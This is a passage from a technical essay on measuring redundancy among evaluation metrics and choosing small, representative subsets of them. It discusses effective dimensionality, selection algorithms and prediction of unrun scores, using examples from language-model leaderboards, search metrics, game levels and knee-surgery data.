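When the correlations differ, the mean of their squares replaces ρ², so very different sets of metrics can get the same result. Four metrics that form two uncorrelated pairs of exact duplicates have an effective dimensionality of 2, and so do four metrics that all correlate at 0.577. In the first set, an evaluator can drop one metric from each pair and lose nothing. In the second, any three metrics explain only 46% of the variation in the fourth, so dropping any metric loses information. Effective dimensionality is a quick way to detect overlap, but it does not give the number of metrics to keep.

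### Six leaderboard scores that behave like two

Sha and Zhao calculated an effective dimensionality of 1.7 for 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models on six benchmarks. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, gets 1.78 for the same models from the correlation matrix. Six benchmarks would give 1.78 if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.69.

BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, were the most correlated pair, at 0.96. Their correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of models, so the overlap doesn't depend on one choice of models. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, the instruction-following test, changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark.

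Sha and Zhao then averaged the six scores using 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model differed from the leader under equal weights in 38% of cases. This share was 12% when the weights were close to equal and 63% when they were very uneven. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

Sha and Zhao attribute this instability to redundancy, but redundancy alone would make the ranking more stable. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no set of positive weights could change the leader. The changes must come from variation the benchmarks do not share, which matters most when the leading models have similar averages. Redundancy instead causes double counting, which under equal weights favours models that do well on BBH and MMLU-Pro.

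Sha and Zhao also analysed 22 benchmarks, question by question where they could, and found that effective dimensionality varied more than twentyfold. It reached 33 for one version of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, and was 1.2 for GAIA, a test of general assistants. GAIA had only three scores per model, so its value could not have exceeded 3. Among the benchmarks without such a low ceiling, the lowest value was 1.5, for BFCL, which tests whether models can call software functions, so the range was still 22 to 1. When they cut the data to 300 tasks and 50 models, BFCL stayed at 1.5 and another version of BigCodeBench fell from 29 to 20, a thirteenfold difference.

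The number of categories in a benchmark was a poor guide to its breadth. Clustering reduced BFCL's 20 categories to seven groups, one of which included simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. The 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro had a mean correlation of 0.95 and an effective dimensionality of 1.1.

### How the form of the data changes the count

Sha and Zhao describe their figures as upper bounds, mainly because most of the data record only whether a model passed or failed each task. Reducing scores to pass or fail weakens the correlations between tasks. If two tasks have normally distributed underlying scores that correlate at 0.8, and half the models pass each task, the pass-or-fail results correlate at only 0.59. For a hundred such tasks, the effective dimensionality would be 1.6 if calculated from the underlying scores and 2.8 if calculated from the pass-or-fail results. In simulations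 with a known number of abilities, Sha and Zhao's measure overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8.

Only eight of BigCodeBench's 29 dimensions varied more than in shuffled data. When Sha and Zhao randomly split the models into halves, only the first dimension was clearly the same in both, and the second was borderline.

The measure can also underestimate the number of real directions, because it gives little weight to minor ones. If three real directions account for 80%, 10% and 10% of the variation, the result is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.5. This may be the case for BFCL, which has an effective dimensionality of 1.5 even though a comparison with random data found three significant directions.

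The choice of which average to subtract from the scores, called centring, also has a large effect. Sha and Zhao subtract each task's average over all models, so that only differences between models remain. When they instead subtracted each model's average over all tasks, BigCodeBench fell from 29 to 4.4 and BFCL rose from 1.5 to 3.1. The benchmarks stayed in the same order, but the ratio between these two fell from about 19 to less than 1.5. Subtracting model averages leaves in differences in task difficulty, which can look like agreement. This could affect *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which found that one component explained 95% of the variation in the scores of 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. It standardised the columns of a 23 × 10 table. If the columns are the models, the 95% may mainly show that the same tasks were hard for every model.

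### Which items the correlations come from

The correlation between two metrics depends as much on the items measured as on the metrics. Suppose that in game levels of equal length, the numbers of gaps and enemies correlate at −0.6 because designers use one or the other. In a collection of short and long levels, both counts rise with length. If each count has a variance of 1 at a fixed length, and length adds a variance of 2 to each, the correlation becomes (2 − 0.6) / (2 + 1) = +0.47.

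The correlation between the leaderboard's mathematics and story-reasoning benchmarks reversed in the same way, from −0.64 among 188 selected models to about +0.5 among all 4,576. Sha and Zhao attribute most of this reversal to the different mix of model sizes, since larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks. But size leaves much of it unexplained, because after they controlled for size, the correlation was still −0.63 in the small group and +0.32 among models of known size in the full collection.

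How the 188 models were selected may explain some of the rest. They were the models with detailed public scores, and well-known models were over-represented. If models become well known by being good at either mathematics or story reasoning, well-known models that are weak at one will tend to be strong at the other, even if the two abilities are unrelated among models in general.

Release dates can have the same effect as size. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how scores on different benchmarks rise together as newer models appear. Developers also rarely run old benchmarks on new models, and new benchmarks often have no results for old models. Two correlations in the same matrix can therefore come from different generations of models.

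Effective dimensionality also depends on which models are compared. Wang found that it rose from 1.78 for all models on the leaderboard to 3.94 for the top 10%. The difference between weak and strong models dominates every benchmark when all models are included, but it is small among the top models, so other differences become visible. A developer choosing between leading models may therefore need benchmarks that look redundant across the whole leaderboard.

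Comparing benchmarks' questions directly avoids the need for scores from a population of models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) records which internal features of a language model become active as the model reads each question, and treats two benchmarks as similar if they activate largely the same features. The result still depends on the one model whose features the method uses.

### Noise that looks like new information

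Random error lowers a metric's correlation with everything else, so a noisy metric can look unique. Suppose two metrics measure the same quality, one perfectly and the other with noise that makes up half its variance. They correlate at √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so predicting the noisy metric from the perfect one gives an R² of 0.5. The unexplained half of the noisy metric's variation appears to be marginal information, but it is all noise.

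Noise inflates effective dimensionality in the same way. Adding a seventh metric that correlates at 0.9 with each of the earlier six leaves it almost unchanged, at 1.19, while adding a column of random numbers instead raises it to 7² / (30.3 + 1) = 1.57.

Disagreement between metrics is hard to interpret. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score the same texts for several qualities. The first principal component explained 85% of the variation for sentiment but 60% on average across the qualities. The paper takes a modest share as a sign that the models interpret the texts differently, but independent noise could produce the same figure. If all seven scores measured the same thing and noise made up 47% of each one's variance, every pair would correlate at 0.53, and the first component would explain (1 + 6 × 0.53) / 7 = 60% of the variation.

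Repeating the measurement separates the two explanations. If a metric correlates at 0.5 with a second run of itself on the same items, only half its variation is repeatable, and R² from other metrics can't be expected to exceed 0.5. An R² of 0.5 would then mean the metric adds nothing to the others. If it correlates at 0.95 with its second run, an R² of 0.5 means that 45% of its variation is a real difference from the other metrics. The Mario study's five simulated runs per level would allow this check for its agent-based metrics.

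Factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, models the variation that benchmarks share separately from the variation specific to each one. Principal components instead treat all variation as shared, with no measurement error, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) prefers factor analysis because a benchmark with a lot of variation of its own can otherwise dominate a component. But this specific variation includes both noise and any real quality that only one benchmark measures. Factor analysis does not separate the two, which someone looking for metrics that add information needs to do.

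Researchers often reported precision at ten, the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, alongside more complex metrics such as average precision. In *Precision-at-ten considered redundant*, Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008) tested which metric best predicted a system's precision at ten on new queries. The complex metrics did at least as well as precision at ten itself, probably because they use more of the list of results and so contain less noise. Whatever precision at ten added on the original queries did not help to predict performance on others, so they concluded that reporting it as well was redundant.

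### Averaging before correlating

Averaging over many items reduces noise, which can turn a weak correlation into a strong one. Suppose a metric's value for a story is the sum of the quality of the system that wrote it, with a variance of 1, and chance differences between stories, with a variance of 9. A second metric includes the same quality but has independent chance differences of the same variance. Across individual stories, the two metrics correlate at 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If each system writes 100 stories, the correlation between the systems' averages is 1 / (1 + 0.09) = 0.92.

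Gupta and colleagues calculated their correlations query by query to avoid what they call the damping effect of averaging, but used averages for prediction because papers usually report them. The choice can matter a lot. On MMLU-Pro, the effective dimensionality was 1.1 for averages over its 14 subjects and 6.8 for individual questions, although the pass-or-fail data also inflate the second figure.

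Averaging doesn't always make metrics look more alike. In BFCL, the second component explained 26% of the variation between category averages but only 5% between individual questions. One possible reason is that a small, unusual category counts as much as a large one after averaging. Someone choosing metrics to filter individual stories should therefore calculate correlations across stories. For comparing systems, the correlations should be across system averages, each based on as many stories as in the final evaluation.

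## Picking a small set from correlated measurements

A ranking of candidates does not show which of them to use together. If a researcher has room for three plots of the Mario levels and picks the three pairs of metrics with the best average ranks, density will be an axis of all three. The six axes will then show only four metrics: density, average height, pipes and jumps per action. This happens because the ranking scores each pair separately, with no penalty for sharing a metric with a higher-ranked pair.

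For the second plot, the researcher could skip every pair that reuses density or average height. The next choice would then be the fifth pair, touching solid tiles and enemy deaths. But this rule would still allow near-duplicates, such as solid tiles on one plot and touching solid tiles on the next. To avoid those too, the researcher has to judge each metric by what it adds to those already chosen.

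### One metric from each group

The simplest method is to cluster the metrics by correlation and keep one from each cluster. Baccini and colleagues found seven clusters among 130 search metrics, so this method would reduce the 130 to seven. An evaluator can keep the metric with the highest average correlation with the others in its cluster, or prefer one that is easy to compute or widely reported. For example, if A and B correlate at 0.9, B and C at 0.7, and A and C at 0.5, B is the best representative because it has the highest average correlation, 0.8.

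Lubba, Sethi and colleagues used this approach to choose catch22, a well-known set of 22 features published in 2019. The features describe time series, such as heart rates or temperatures recorded over time. The researchers began with 4,791 features and tested how well each one alone could classify the series in 93 datasets. They grouped the strong features that performed well and poorly on the same datasets, then kept one from each group. Compared with the full collection, the 22 features were about 7% less accurate on average but roughly a thousand times faster to compute.

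The accuracy test matters as much as the clustering. Clustering alone would put a column of random numbers in its own group and always select it. It would also select only one measurement from each group, whether the group has thirty members or one.

### Adding one metric at a time

Greedy forward selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the metric that helps most, given those already chosen. Gupta and colleagues used it to rank 23 search metrics by their covariances. At each step, they score every remaining metric i as

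score of i = sum over all remaining metrics j of σᵢⱼ² / σᵢᵢ

Here σᵢⱼ is the covariance of metrics i and j, and σᵢᵢ is the variance of i. The sum includes i itself. The score is the total variance, across all the remaining metrics, that i would explain. After choosing i, they update every remaining variance and covariance:

new σⱼₖ = σⱼₖ − σⱼᵢ × σᵢₖ / σᵢᵢ

This subtracts whatever the chosen metric already explains, so a near-duplicate has little left to offer at the next step.

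Take three metrics, each with a variance of 1, where A and B correlate at 0.9, A and C at 0.2, and B and C at 0.1. A's first score is 1 + 0.9² + 0.2² = 1.85. B scores 1.82 and C scores 1.05, so A goes first. The update then gives:

| | Before choosing A | After choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of B | 1 | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| Variance of C | 1 | 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 |
| Covariance of B and C | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08 |

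B now scores 0.19 + 0.08² / 0.19 = 0.22 and C scores 0.96 + 0.08² / 0.96 = 0.97, so C goes second.

Gupta and colleagues' stated aim is to find the set with the largest determinant. For standardised metrics, the determinant of the correlation matrix is the product of each metric's marginal information, taking the metrics one after another. It is 1 if all the metrics are uncorrelated and 0 if one is an exact linear combination of the others. For two metrics it is 1 − ρ², which gives 0.96 for A and C but 0.99 for B and C. The greedy method misses B and C because it can't undo its first choice. The loss is small here, since A and C explain 93.9% of the total variance of the three metrics, compared with 94.1% for B and C.

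The metrics should not be rescaled after the update, because raising B's remaining variance from 0.19 back to 1 would make B look as informative as C. Cumming and Wooff (2007), in *Dimension reduction via principal variables*, warn that rescaling leads to choosing several variables from one correlated block and ignoring independent ones. In their simulations, one method that rescales chose a bad set in every run.

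Among search metrics, mean average precision, precision and nDCG, each calculated over 1,000 results, took the first three places. Rank-biased precision, expected reciprocal rank and R-precision followed. Reciprocal rank, which depends only on the position of the first relevant result, came last.

This ranking is a questionable guide to which metrics to report. Gupta and colleagues found that nDCG was highly correlated with mean average precision and R-precision, yet all three are in the top six. Precision over 1,000 results had the weakest correlations with the other metrics, which helps explain why it ranked second, but few people read 1,000 search results. Reciprocal rank suits someone who wants a single correct answer, but Gupta and colleagues deliberately left such needs out of the ranking. They caution that an uncorrelated metric may be irrelevant to a particular evaluation.

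### Removing metrics or trying every set

Backward elimination starts with all the metrics and repeatedly drops the most redundant one. In the example with three metrics, the other two explain 82.2% of A, 81.7% of B and 7.4% of C. Dropping A leaves B and C, the pair that greedy addition missed. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, their backward method always returned the set with the largest determinant, though they had no proof that it must.

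Their published steps, taken literally, subtract what a discarded metric explains from the remaining metrics. This subtraction is correct only for a metric the evaluator keeps. With A discarded, B's variance would shrink to 0.19 and B would be discarded next, so the evaluator would lose both near-duplicates. The correct step is to delete A's row and column and recalculate each R² from the smaller matrix.

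Backward elimination also needs more items than metrics. Desai and colleagues had 56 benchmarks but only 53 models, so at the start every benchmark would be perfectly predictable from the others, and R² would be no help in choosing which to drop. Forward selection avoids this because its first steps use only one or two predictors.

Exhaustive search scores every possible set of a given size and keeps the best. Choosing four of the eighteen Mario metrics this way means scoring 3,060 sets, whereas greedy selection makes only 18 + 17 + 16 + 15 = 66 comparisons. Some algorithms can rule out many sets without scoring them. *The subselect R package* (Cadima, Cerdeira and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds the best set quickly for up to about 30 variables but becomes impractical beyond roughly 35. An evaluator who has 18 or 23 metrics and knows how "best" should be defined therefore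 has little reason to use greedy selection.

### Determinant or explained variance

In 1984, the statistician George McCabe studied how to choose a subset of variables that can stand in for the full set, which he called "principal variables". An evaluator who uses them can stop measuring the other variables, which isn't possible with principal components because each component is a weighted sum of every variable. McCabe considered twelve criteria for choosing the subset and showed that these criteria reduce to four. The two most relevant here are the determinant and explained variance. Explained variance is the average R² over all the metrics when they are predicted from the chosen ones, with each chosen metric counted as 1.

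The two criteria can lead to very different sets. The determinant is larger when the chosen metrics are unlike one another, whereas explained variance depends on how closely they resemble the metrics left out. McCabe's result connects the determinant to the left-out metrics, because the determinant of the full matrix equals that of the chosen set times that of the variation the chosen set leaves unexplained. The full determinant is fixed, so maximising the first factor minimises the second. But the second factor can be tiny because one left-out metric is almost perfectly predictable, even if the others are hardly predictable at all.

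Cumming and Wooff compared the criteria on 19 measurements of 599 patients about to have a knee replaced. They chose seven of the 19 measurements, which gives 50,388 possible sets. They also ran 500 simulations for each of four kinds of data, in which they knew which variables were redundant.

| Method | Variance explained by 7 of 19 knee measurements | Simulations in which it found the best set |
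|---|---|---|
| Every set, largest determinant | 50.8% | 69% |
| Every set, most explained variance | 58.5% | 99.9% |
| Greedy addition | 58.4% | 83% |
| Backward elimination by R² | 50.9% | 60% |

The first column favours the second method because it reports the quantity that method maximises. The simulations are a fairer test, and the determinant did worse there too. Backward elimination by R² approximates the determinant rule, so its similar result on the knee data is expected. Greedy addition, which here used a score similar to that of Gupta and colleagues, came within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible set. It took 0.15 seconds, while the exhaustive search took 109 seconds.

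*Submodular Benchmark Selection* supports the same conclusion for language models. It judged selection rules by how well the chosen benchmarks predicted held-out models' scores on the remaining benchmarks. Across eleven tables of results, rules that reward coverage of all the benchmarks did best wherever there was enough data to estimate the correlations. The entropy rule, which corresponds to the logarithm of the determinant, did worse because it favours benchmarks that the rest of the selection predicts poorly, and these are not necessarily good at predicting others.

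Facility location, one of the successful rules, scores a set by how well the single best substitute in the set matches each benchmark. Withington and Tokarchuk's alternative metric correlation works in almost the same way, taking the larger of each omitted metric's correlations with the two axes. Selecting by facility location predicted practically as well as selecting by explained variance, and its selections are easier to interpret because each omitted benchmark has one named substitute.

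### What the greedy guarantee covers

Gupta and colleagues state that their greedy set is guaranteed to be at least 63% as good as the best one. The figure comes from a classical theorem (1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63) that requires the score to be submodular, meaning the gain from adding an item never grows as the set gets larger. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) notes that the score must also be monotone, meaning it never falls when an item is added.

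The determinant isn't submodular, as the three-metric example shows. Adding C to A changes the determinant from 1 to 0.96, a gain of −0.04. Adding C to the larger set of A and B changes it from 0.19 to 0.176, a higher gain of −0.014. The logarithm of the determinant is submodular, and its gains for the same two additions are −0.041 and −0.077.

The logarithm fails the other requirement. For standardised metrics it starts at 0 and falls whenever a new metric correlates with the set. The greedy pair scores ln 0.96 = −0.041 and the best pair ln 0.99 = −0.010, and a guarantee of 63% of the best score is meaningless when the scores are negative. *Some Inapproximability Results of MAP Inference and Exponentiated Determinantal Point Processes* (2021) uses the condition that every eigenvalue of the matrix is at least 1, which would fix this. But the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average 1,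 so they meet the condition only if all the metrics are uncorrelated and there is no redundancy to remove.

Gupta and colleagues also state that the error can't exceed 27%. But even where the theorem applies, a guaranteed minimum of 63% allows a shortfall of up to 37%.

Their selection score measures explained variance, not the determinant. Explained variance never falls when a metric is added, but it isn't submodular. In the earlier example of gaps and enemies that correlate at −0.5, each count alone explains 23% of the variation in hazards, and together they explain 91%. The second count therefore adds 68 percentage points, about three times as much as the first. A greedy method can overlook such a pair because neither metric explains much on its own.

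Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, proved a weaker guarantee for this situation, where the aim is to predict one variable from a few others. It depends on the submodularity ratio γ, which is the smallest ratio of the summed gains from adding items separately to the gain from adding them together. The greedy set achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible R². For gaps and enemies, γ = (0.23 + 0.23) / 0.91 = 0.5, so the guarantee is 39%.

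Strong correlation between metrics can push the guarantee for greedy selection close to 0, but greedy selection usually does much better than its guarantee. Das and Kempe found that it often performed very well even on highly correlated data, and the knee measurements are another example. An evaluator who wants the full 63% guarantee can use facility location, which meets the theorem's conditions. For a small pool, comparing the greedy set with the best set found by exhaustive search is more informative than any guarantee.

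### Four benchmarks out of twelve

Navasardyan and Davtyan applied greedy selection to their 12 benchmarks of spatial and physical reasoning. They wanted benchmarks that separate models and add something to those already chosen, so they defined the utility of benchmark b, given the selected set S, as

U(b | S) = g(b) × (1 − R²)

R² is the share of b's variation that the selected benchmarks reproduce. The spread g is the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between two models' scores divided by twice the mean score. The first five choices were:

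| Benchmark | What it tests | Spread g | R² from earlier choices | Utility | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to a described location | 0.343 | 0 | 0.343 | 38.8% |
| MindCube | Understanding a scene from a few views | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 54.6% |
| VSI-Bench | Spatial reasoning from video | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 67.5% |
| BLINK | Visual perception across several images | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.097 | 78.5% |
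| Where2Place | Pointing to free space | 0.265 | 0.783 | 0.058 | 85.0% |

Where2Place has the second-largest spread of the twelve benchmarks, but it is picked only fifth because RefSpatial-Bench already covers most of what it measures. Navasardyan and Davtyan stopped at four benchmarks, which keep 78.5% of the total utility.

They multiply the two terms because a benchmark that fails on either is not worth running. For example, a benchmark might give nearly every model the same score, with a spread of 0.01, and be one that the selected benchmarks can't predict at all. Adding the terms would give it 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, almost the same as BLINK's 0.106 + 0.913 = 1.02. Multiplying them gives it 0.01, compared with 0.097 for BLINK. Multiplication also removes the need to decide how to weight spread against new information, since doubling every spread leaves the order unchanged.

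The 78.5% is a share of the summed utilities at all twelve steps, not of all the information the twelve benchmarks provide about the models. Almost half of the amount kept comes from the large spread of the first benchmark, and that spread depends on how the scores are expressed. The Gini coefficient divides by the mean, so it favours hard benchmarks with low average scores. If the results were written as error rates, the spread of RefSpatial-Bench would fall from 0.343 to 0.146, while that of SAT, a test of reasoning about moving scenes, would rise from 0.097 to 0.212, and SAT would be chosen first.

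This preference is partly intended, because Navasardyan and Davtyan wanted to penalise benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. But they did not test other measures of spread. When they forced the method to start with VSI-Bench or BLINK, it still chose the same four benchmarks. When they started it with Where2Place, SAT or the robotics benchmark RoboSpatial, it chose three of the original four but not BLINK, and the share of utility kept by four benchmarks fell to between 69% and 75%.

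A smaller set also changes how much each ability counts in an average. This matters because merging the near-duplicates alone had moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places. Pointing accounts for two of the original twelve benchmarks, or 17% of an equally weighted average, but one of the selected four, or 25%. Removing duplicates gave pointing more weight because the selection removed a larger share of the other benchmarks.

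### Keeping out noise

The utility formula can also give a useless benchmark a high utility. If a thirteenth benchmark gave each model a random score between 0 and 100, its Gini coefficient would be about 0.33 and its R² close to 0, for a utility of about 0.33. It would be chosen second, far ahead of MindCube.

Explained variance has the same weakness. Suppose eight of ten metrics measure story quality and correlate with one another at 0.8, while the other two are random numbers. One quality metric explains all of its own variance and 64% of the variance in each of the other seven. Adding a second quality metric explains the remaining 36% of that metric's variance and raises the R² of the other six from 0.64 to 0.71, a total gain of about 0.79. Adding a random metric instead gains 1, because it explains all of its own variance, so the greedy method picks a random metric second.

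Running each benchmark twice also guards against this. If r is the correlation between the two runs, an evaluator can replace 1 − R² with r − R², treating negative results as 0. Random scores have an r of 0, so they get a value of 0 and are not selected.

Published scores do not include the repeated runs that this requires, as Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge, but the number of questions allows a partial check. BLINK has 3,807 questions and an average score of 65%, so if the answers are independent, a model's score has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of questions. Scores differ between models with a standard deviation of 12.3 points, so chance in the choice of questions accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

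It accounts for about a tenth for SAT, which has 150 questions. BLINK's distinctiveness is therefore unlikely to come from having too few questions. It could still come from differences in prompts and settings, since different organisations published most of the scores in the table.

A metric can be reliable without being relevant. The length of a level's file name is perfectly repeatable and probably unrelated to every other metric, but it doesn't matter to players. To exclude it, the evaluator needs a relevance criterion, which scores each metric against something they want to know.

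The best-known method that combines relevance with redundancy is mRMR, short for minimum redundancy, maximum relevance. Peng, Long and Ding described it in 2005 for choosing the inputs to a classifier. At each step it adds the candidate with the highest value of

relevance to the target − average redundancy with the features already chosen

They measured both with mutual information, which can also detect U-shaped relationships. The example below uses absolute correlations instead, with players' difficulty ratings as the target.

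| Metric | Relevance | Correlation with enemies | Value at step 2 | Correlation with jumps | Value at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies | 0.60 | | chosen first | | |
| Jumps | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.20 | | |
| Gaps | 0.55 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| File name length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 rightly selects the number of jumps over the number of gaps, because the number of gaps is largely redundant with the number of enemies. At step 3, however, file name length is selected because its value of 0 is the highest. The method subtracts redundancy from relevance, so a completely irrelevant measurement can still be selected if it has no redundancy. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring a minimum relevance before selection starts, as the accuracy test did for catch22.

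Where no target exists, expert judgement can take its place. Cumming and Wooff asked a clinician to rate each knee measurement from 0 to 10 for ease of collection and for clinical usefulness. They added the two ratings and multiplied each variable's selection score by the sum. The new set included walking ability and how far the knee bends, neither of which the unweighted method had chosen. It explained between 1 and 5 percentage points less of the variance at the four times when patients were examined, a small loss for measurements that a clinician considers more useful.

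### Predicting the scores that were not measured

If a few benchmarks account for most of the variation in the others, an evaluator can run those few and estimate the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried this with public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23%) were available.

Their method, BenchPress, first stretches percentage scores near 0 and 100, where models bunch together, and standardises the scores on each benchmark. It then predicts each score by adding an overall level, adjustments for the model and the benchmark, and a correction based on two hidden factors that describe which kinds of benchmark suit which models. Using two factors gave the lowest prediction error. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores at random, the median error was 4.6 points.

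They then used greedy selection to find the benchmarks most worth running. At each step they added the one that most reduced the median error over the whole table. Choosing five this way takes 655 comparisons, while an exhaustive search would need about 321 million. The five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). With these five scores known, the median error was 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for five cheaper benchmarks.

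The median error of 3.93 is somewhat too low because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count the five measured scores as predictions with zero error. The table has 31 scores per model on average, so if every model had all five, about 16% of the errors would be zero by definition. The overall median would then be the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that were actually predicted. They also chose the five benchmarks using the same table they used to measure the error, and they advise repeating the selection for any other table.

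A stricter test predicted the scores of 27 models, each from only the models released before it. The median error was 9.20 points with one of the new model's scores revealed at random, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten. Revealed scores again count as zero error. This matters most when ten are revealed, because a third of the errors are then zero for a model with 30 known scores.

Predictions that are off by four or five points are accurate enough for deciding whether a benchmark is worth running, but often not for telling close competitors apart. Such data don't allow much better accuracy, because changing the software that runs a benchmark can shift a score by more than five points. The errors vary widely, partly in predictable ways. Predictions are better for benchmarks that have many known scores and correlate closely with at least one other benchmark, and for models that resemble others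 in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used signs like these, together with the disagreement between several prediction methods, to identify the most trustworthy fifth of predictions, which had a median error of 1.83 points.

Selecting for prediction can also favour near-duplicates. The ten best cheap benchmarks included the AIME mathematics competition from two different years. Zeng and Papailiopoulos explain that a second, similar test averages out some of the noise in the first, which helps when many other scores depend on the same ability. A determinant rule would penalise the second test for its similarity. The choice depends on whether the evaluator wants an accurate estimate of one important ability or information about another.

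Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not conclude that the other 128 benchmarks are unnecessary. A predicted score can't show which questions a model fails or whether the test was in the model's training data. The method is also unreliable for a model with an unusual mix of strengths, because the table contains no similar model to base the prediction on.

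## Choosing a subset that preserves the full set's rankings

Removing near-duplicates can change which system leads, because qualities that many metrics measure then count for less. An evaluator who trusts the full collection and only wants to run less of it needs a subset that ranks the systems similarly. Makers of large benchmarks often publish such "lite" versions. For example, BIG-bench has more than 200 language-model tasks, and its lite version has 24.

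*Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) gives two definitions of a representative subset of metrics. It treats each metric as a voter that ranks the systems, so choosing a subset resembles choosing a small assembly that represents an electorate.

Suppose 80 identical metrics rank system A above system B, and another 20, also identical to each other, rank B above A. A method that removes redundancy would keep one metric of each kind, and the two systems would tie. A representative subset could keep four of the first kind and one of the second, so A would still lead by four to one. Three of these five metrics are redundant, but they preserve the balance of the full set.

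### Positional representation

The first definition, positional representation, depends on a group size g. Let C(N, r, a) be the number of metrics in the full set N that place system a in the top r, and let C(K, r, a) be the same count for the subset K. For every system and every cutoff r, the subset must satisfy

C(K, r, a) ≥ ⌊C(N, r, a) / g⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with 100 metrics and g = 10. If 23 metrics rank a system first, at least two of the metrics kept must do so, because 23 / 10 rounds down to 2. If 76 metrics place it first or second, at least seven of those kept must as well.

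A smaller g ensures that smaller groups of metrics are represented, but it requires a larger subset. With g = 10, a system that only nine metrics rank first may not be ranked first by any metric in the subset. The evaluator has to keep every metric if g = 1. In general, the subset needs at least n / g metrics, rounded down, where n is the size of the full set. This follows from setting r to the total number of systems, since every metric then ranks every system in its top r.

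The definition sets a minimum for how many of the chosen metrics must rank a system high, but not for how many must rank it low. If 23 of the 100 metrics rank a system last, the other 77 rank it higher, so at least seven metrics in a subset of ten must also rank it higher. Anywhere from zero to three of the ten could therefore rank it last, and the subset could leave out all of the system's worst results. A system can also get too many high ranks. One that comes first on 23 of the 100 metrics could come first on every metric kept, as long as the subset meets the minimums for the other systems.

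### Positional proportionality

The second definition, positional proportionality, limits errors in both directions. It requires that for every system and cutoff,

|C(N, r, a) / n − C(K, r, a) / k| ≤ ε

where k is the number of metrics kept and ε is the largest error the evaluator will accept. With ε = 0.04, a system that 20 of 100 metrics rank first must come first on between 16% and 24% of those kept. A system that 23 metrics rank last must come last on between 19% and 27%, so its bad results can't disappear.

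Small subsets can't always meet such a narrow limit. In a subset of ten metrics, the share that ranks a given system first is always a multiple of 10%. If 25 of the full set's 100 metrics rank that system first, the subset's share must lie between 21% and 29%, and no multiple of 10% falls in that range.

Neither definition implies the other. For example, if all 100 metrics rank the systems identically, any one of them satisfies proportionality with ε = 0, but positional representation with g = 10 requires ten of them because it counts metrics instead of comparing shares. Procaccia and colleagues nevertheless expect proportionality to typically need more metrics than representation when ε = g / n.

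### The colouring algorithm

Procaccia and colleagues give a fast greedy algorithm for positional representation. It goes through all the rankings from the top position down, counting how often each system has appeared. Whenever a system has appeared g times, the algorithm gives those g appearances a new colour and restarts the count for that system. Each colour therefore marks a group of g metrics. The algorithm then repeatedly adds the metric with the most colours not yet in the subset, until the subset includes at least one metric of every colour.

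Their example has four metrics, six systems (U to Z) and g = 2. The last column lists the colours the algorithm assigns at each position.

| Position | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Metric 4 | New colours and the metrics that have them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | W | W | X: 1 and 2; W: 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Y | Z | Y | Z | Y: 1 and 3; Z: 2 and 4 |
| 3 | U | V | V | U | U: 1 and 4; V: 2 and 3 |
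| 4 | Z | Y | Z | Y | Z: 1 and 3; Y: 2 and 4 |
| 5 | V | U | U | V | V: 1 and 4; U: 2 and 3 |
| 6 | W | W | X | X | W: 1 and 2; X: 3 and 4 |

Each metric has six of the twelve colours. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie by choosing metric 1. Six colours remain, and each of the other metrics has four of these. If it chooses metric 2 next, metrics 3 and 4 each have both of the remaining colours, so it adds metric 3 and stops.

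The minimum of n / g would be two metrics, but no two are enough here. With only metrics 1 and 2, for example, system W would come last on both, although it comes first on half of the full set. Any other pair fails in the same way, because the two metrics left out always share a colour.

Covering every colour guarantees positional representation, but the definition requires less. Suppose metrics 1 and 2 rank a system first and metrics 3 and 4 rank it second. With g = 2, the system gets two colours, so the algorithm must pick a metric from each pair, even though metrics 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the definition for that system. The algorithm can therefore keep more metrics than necessary. An integer program avoids this by searching for the smallest valid subset, but it may take very long on large problems.

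### How many metrics the guarantees require

For n metrics and m systems, Procaccia and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm never selects more than about (n / g) × (1 + ln m) metrics. For 100 metrics, 20 systems and g = 10, this is 10 × (1 + 3.0) = 40, compared with a minimum of ten. Doubling the number of systems in this example adds only about seven metrics to the bound. The size of the pool affects the bound only through n / g, so if g is always a tenth of the pool, the bound is the same for 1,000 metrics as for 100.

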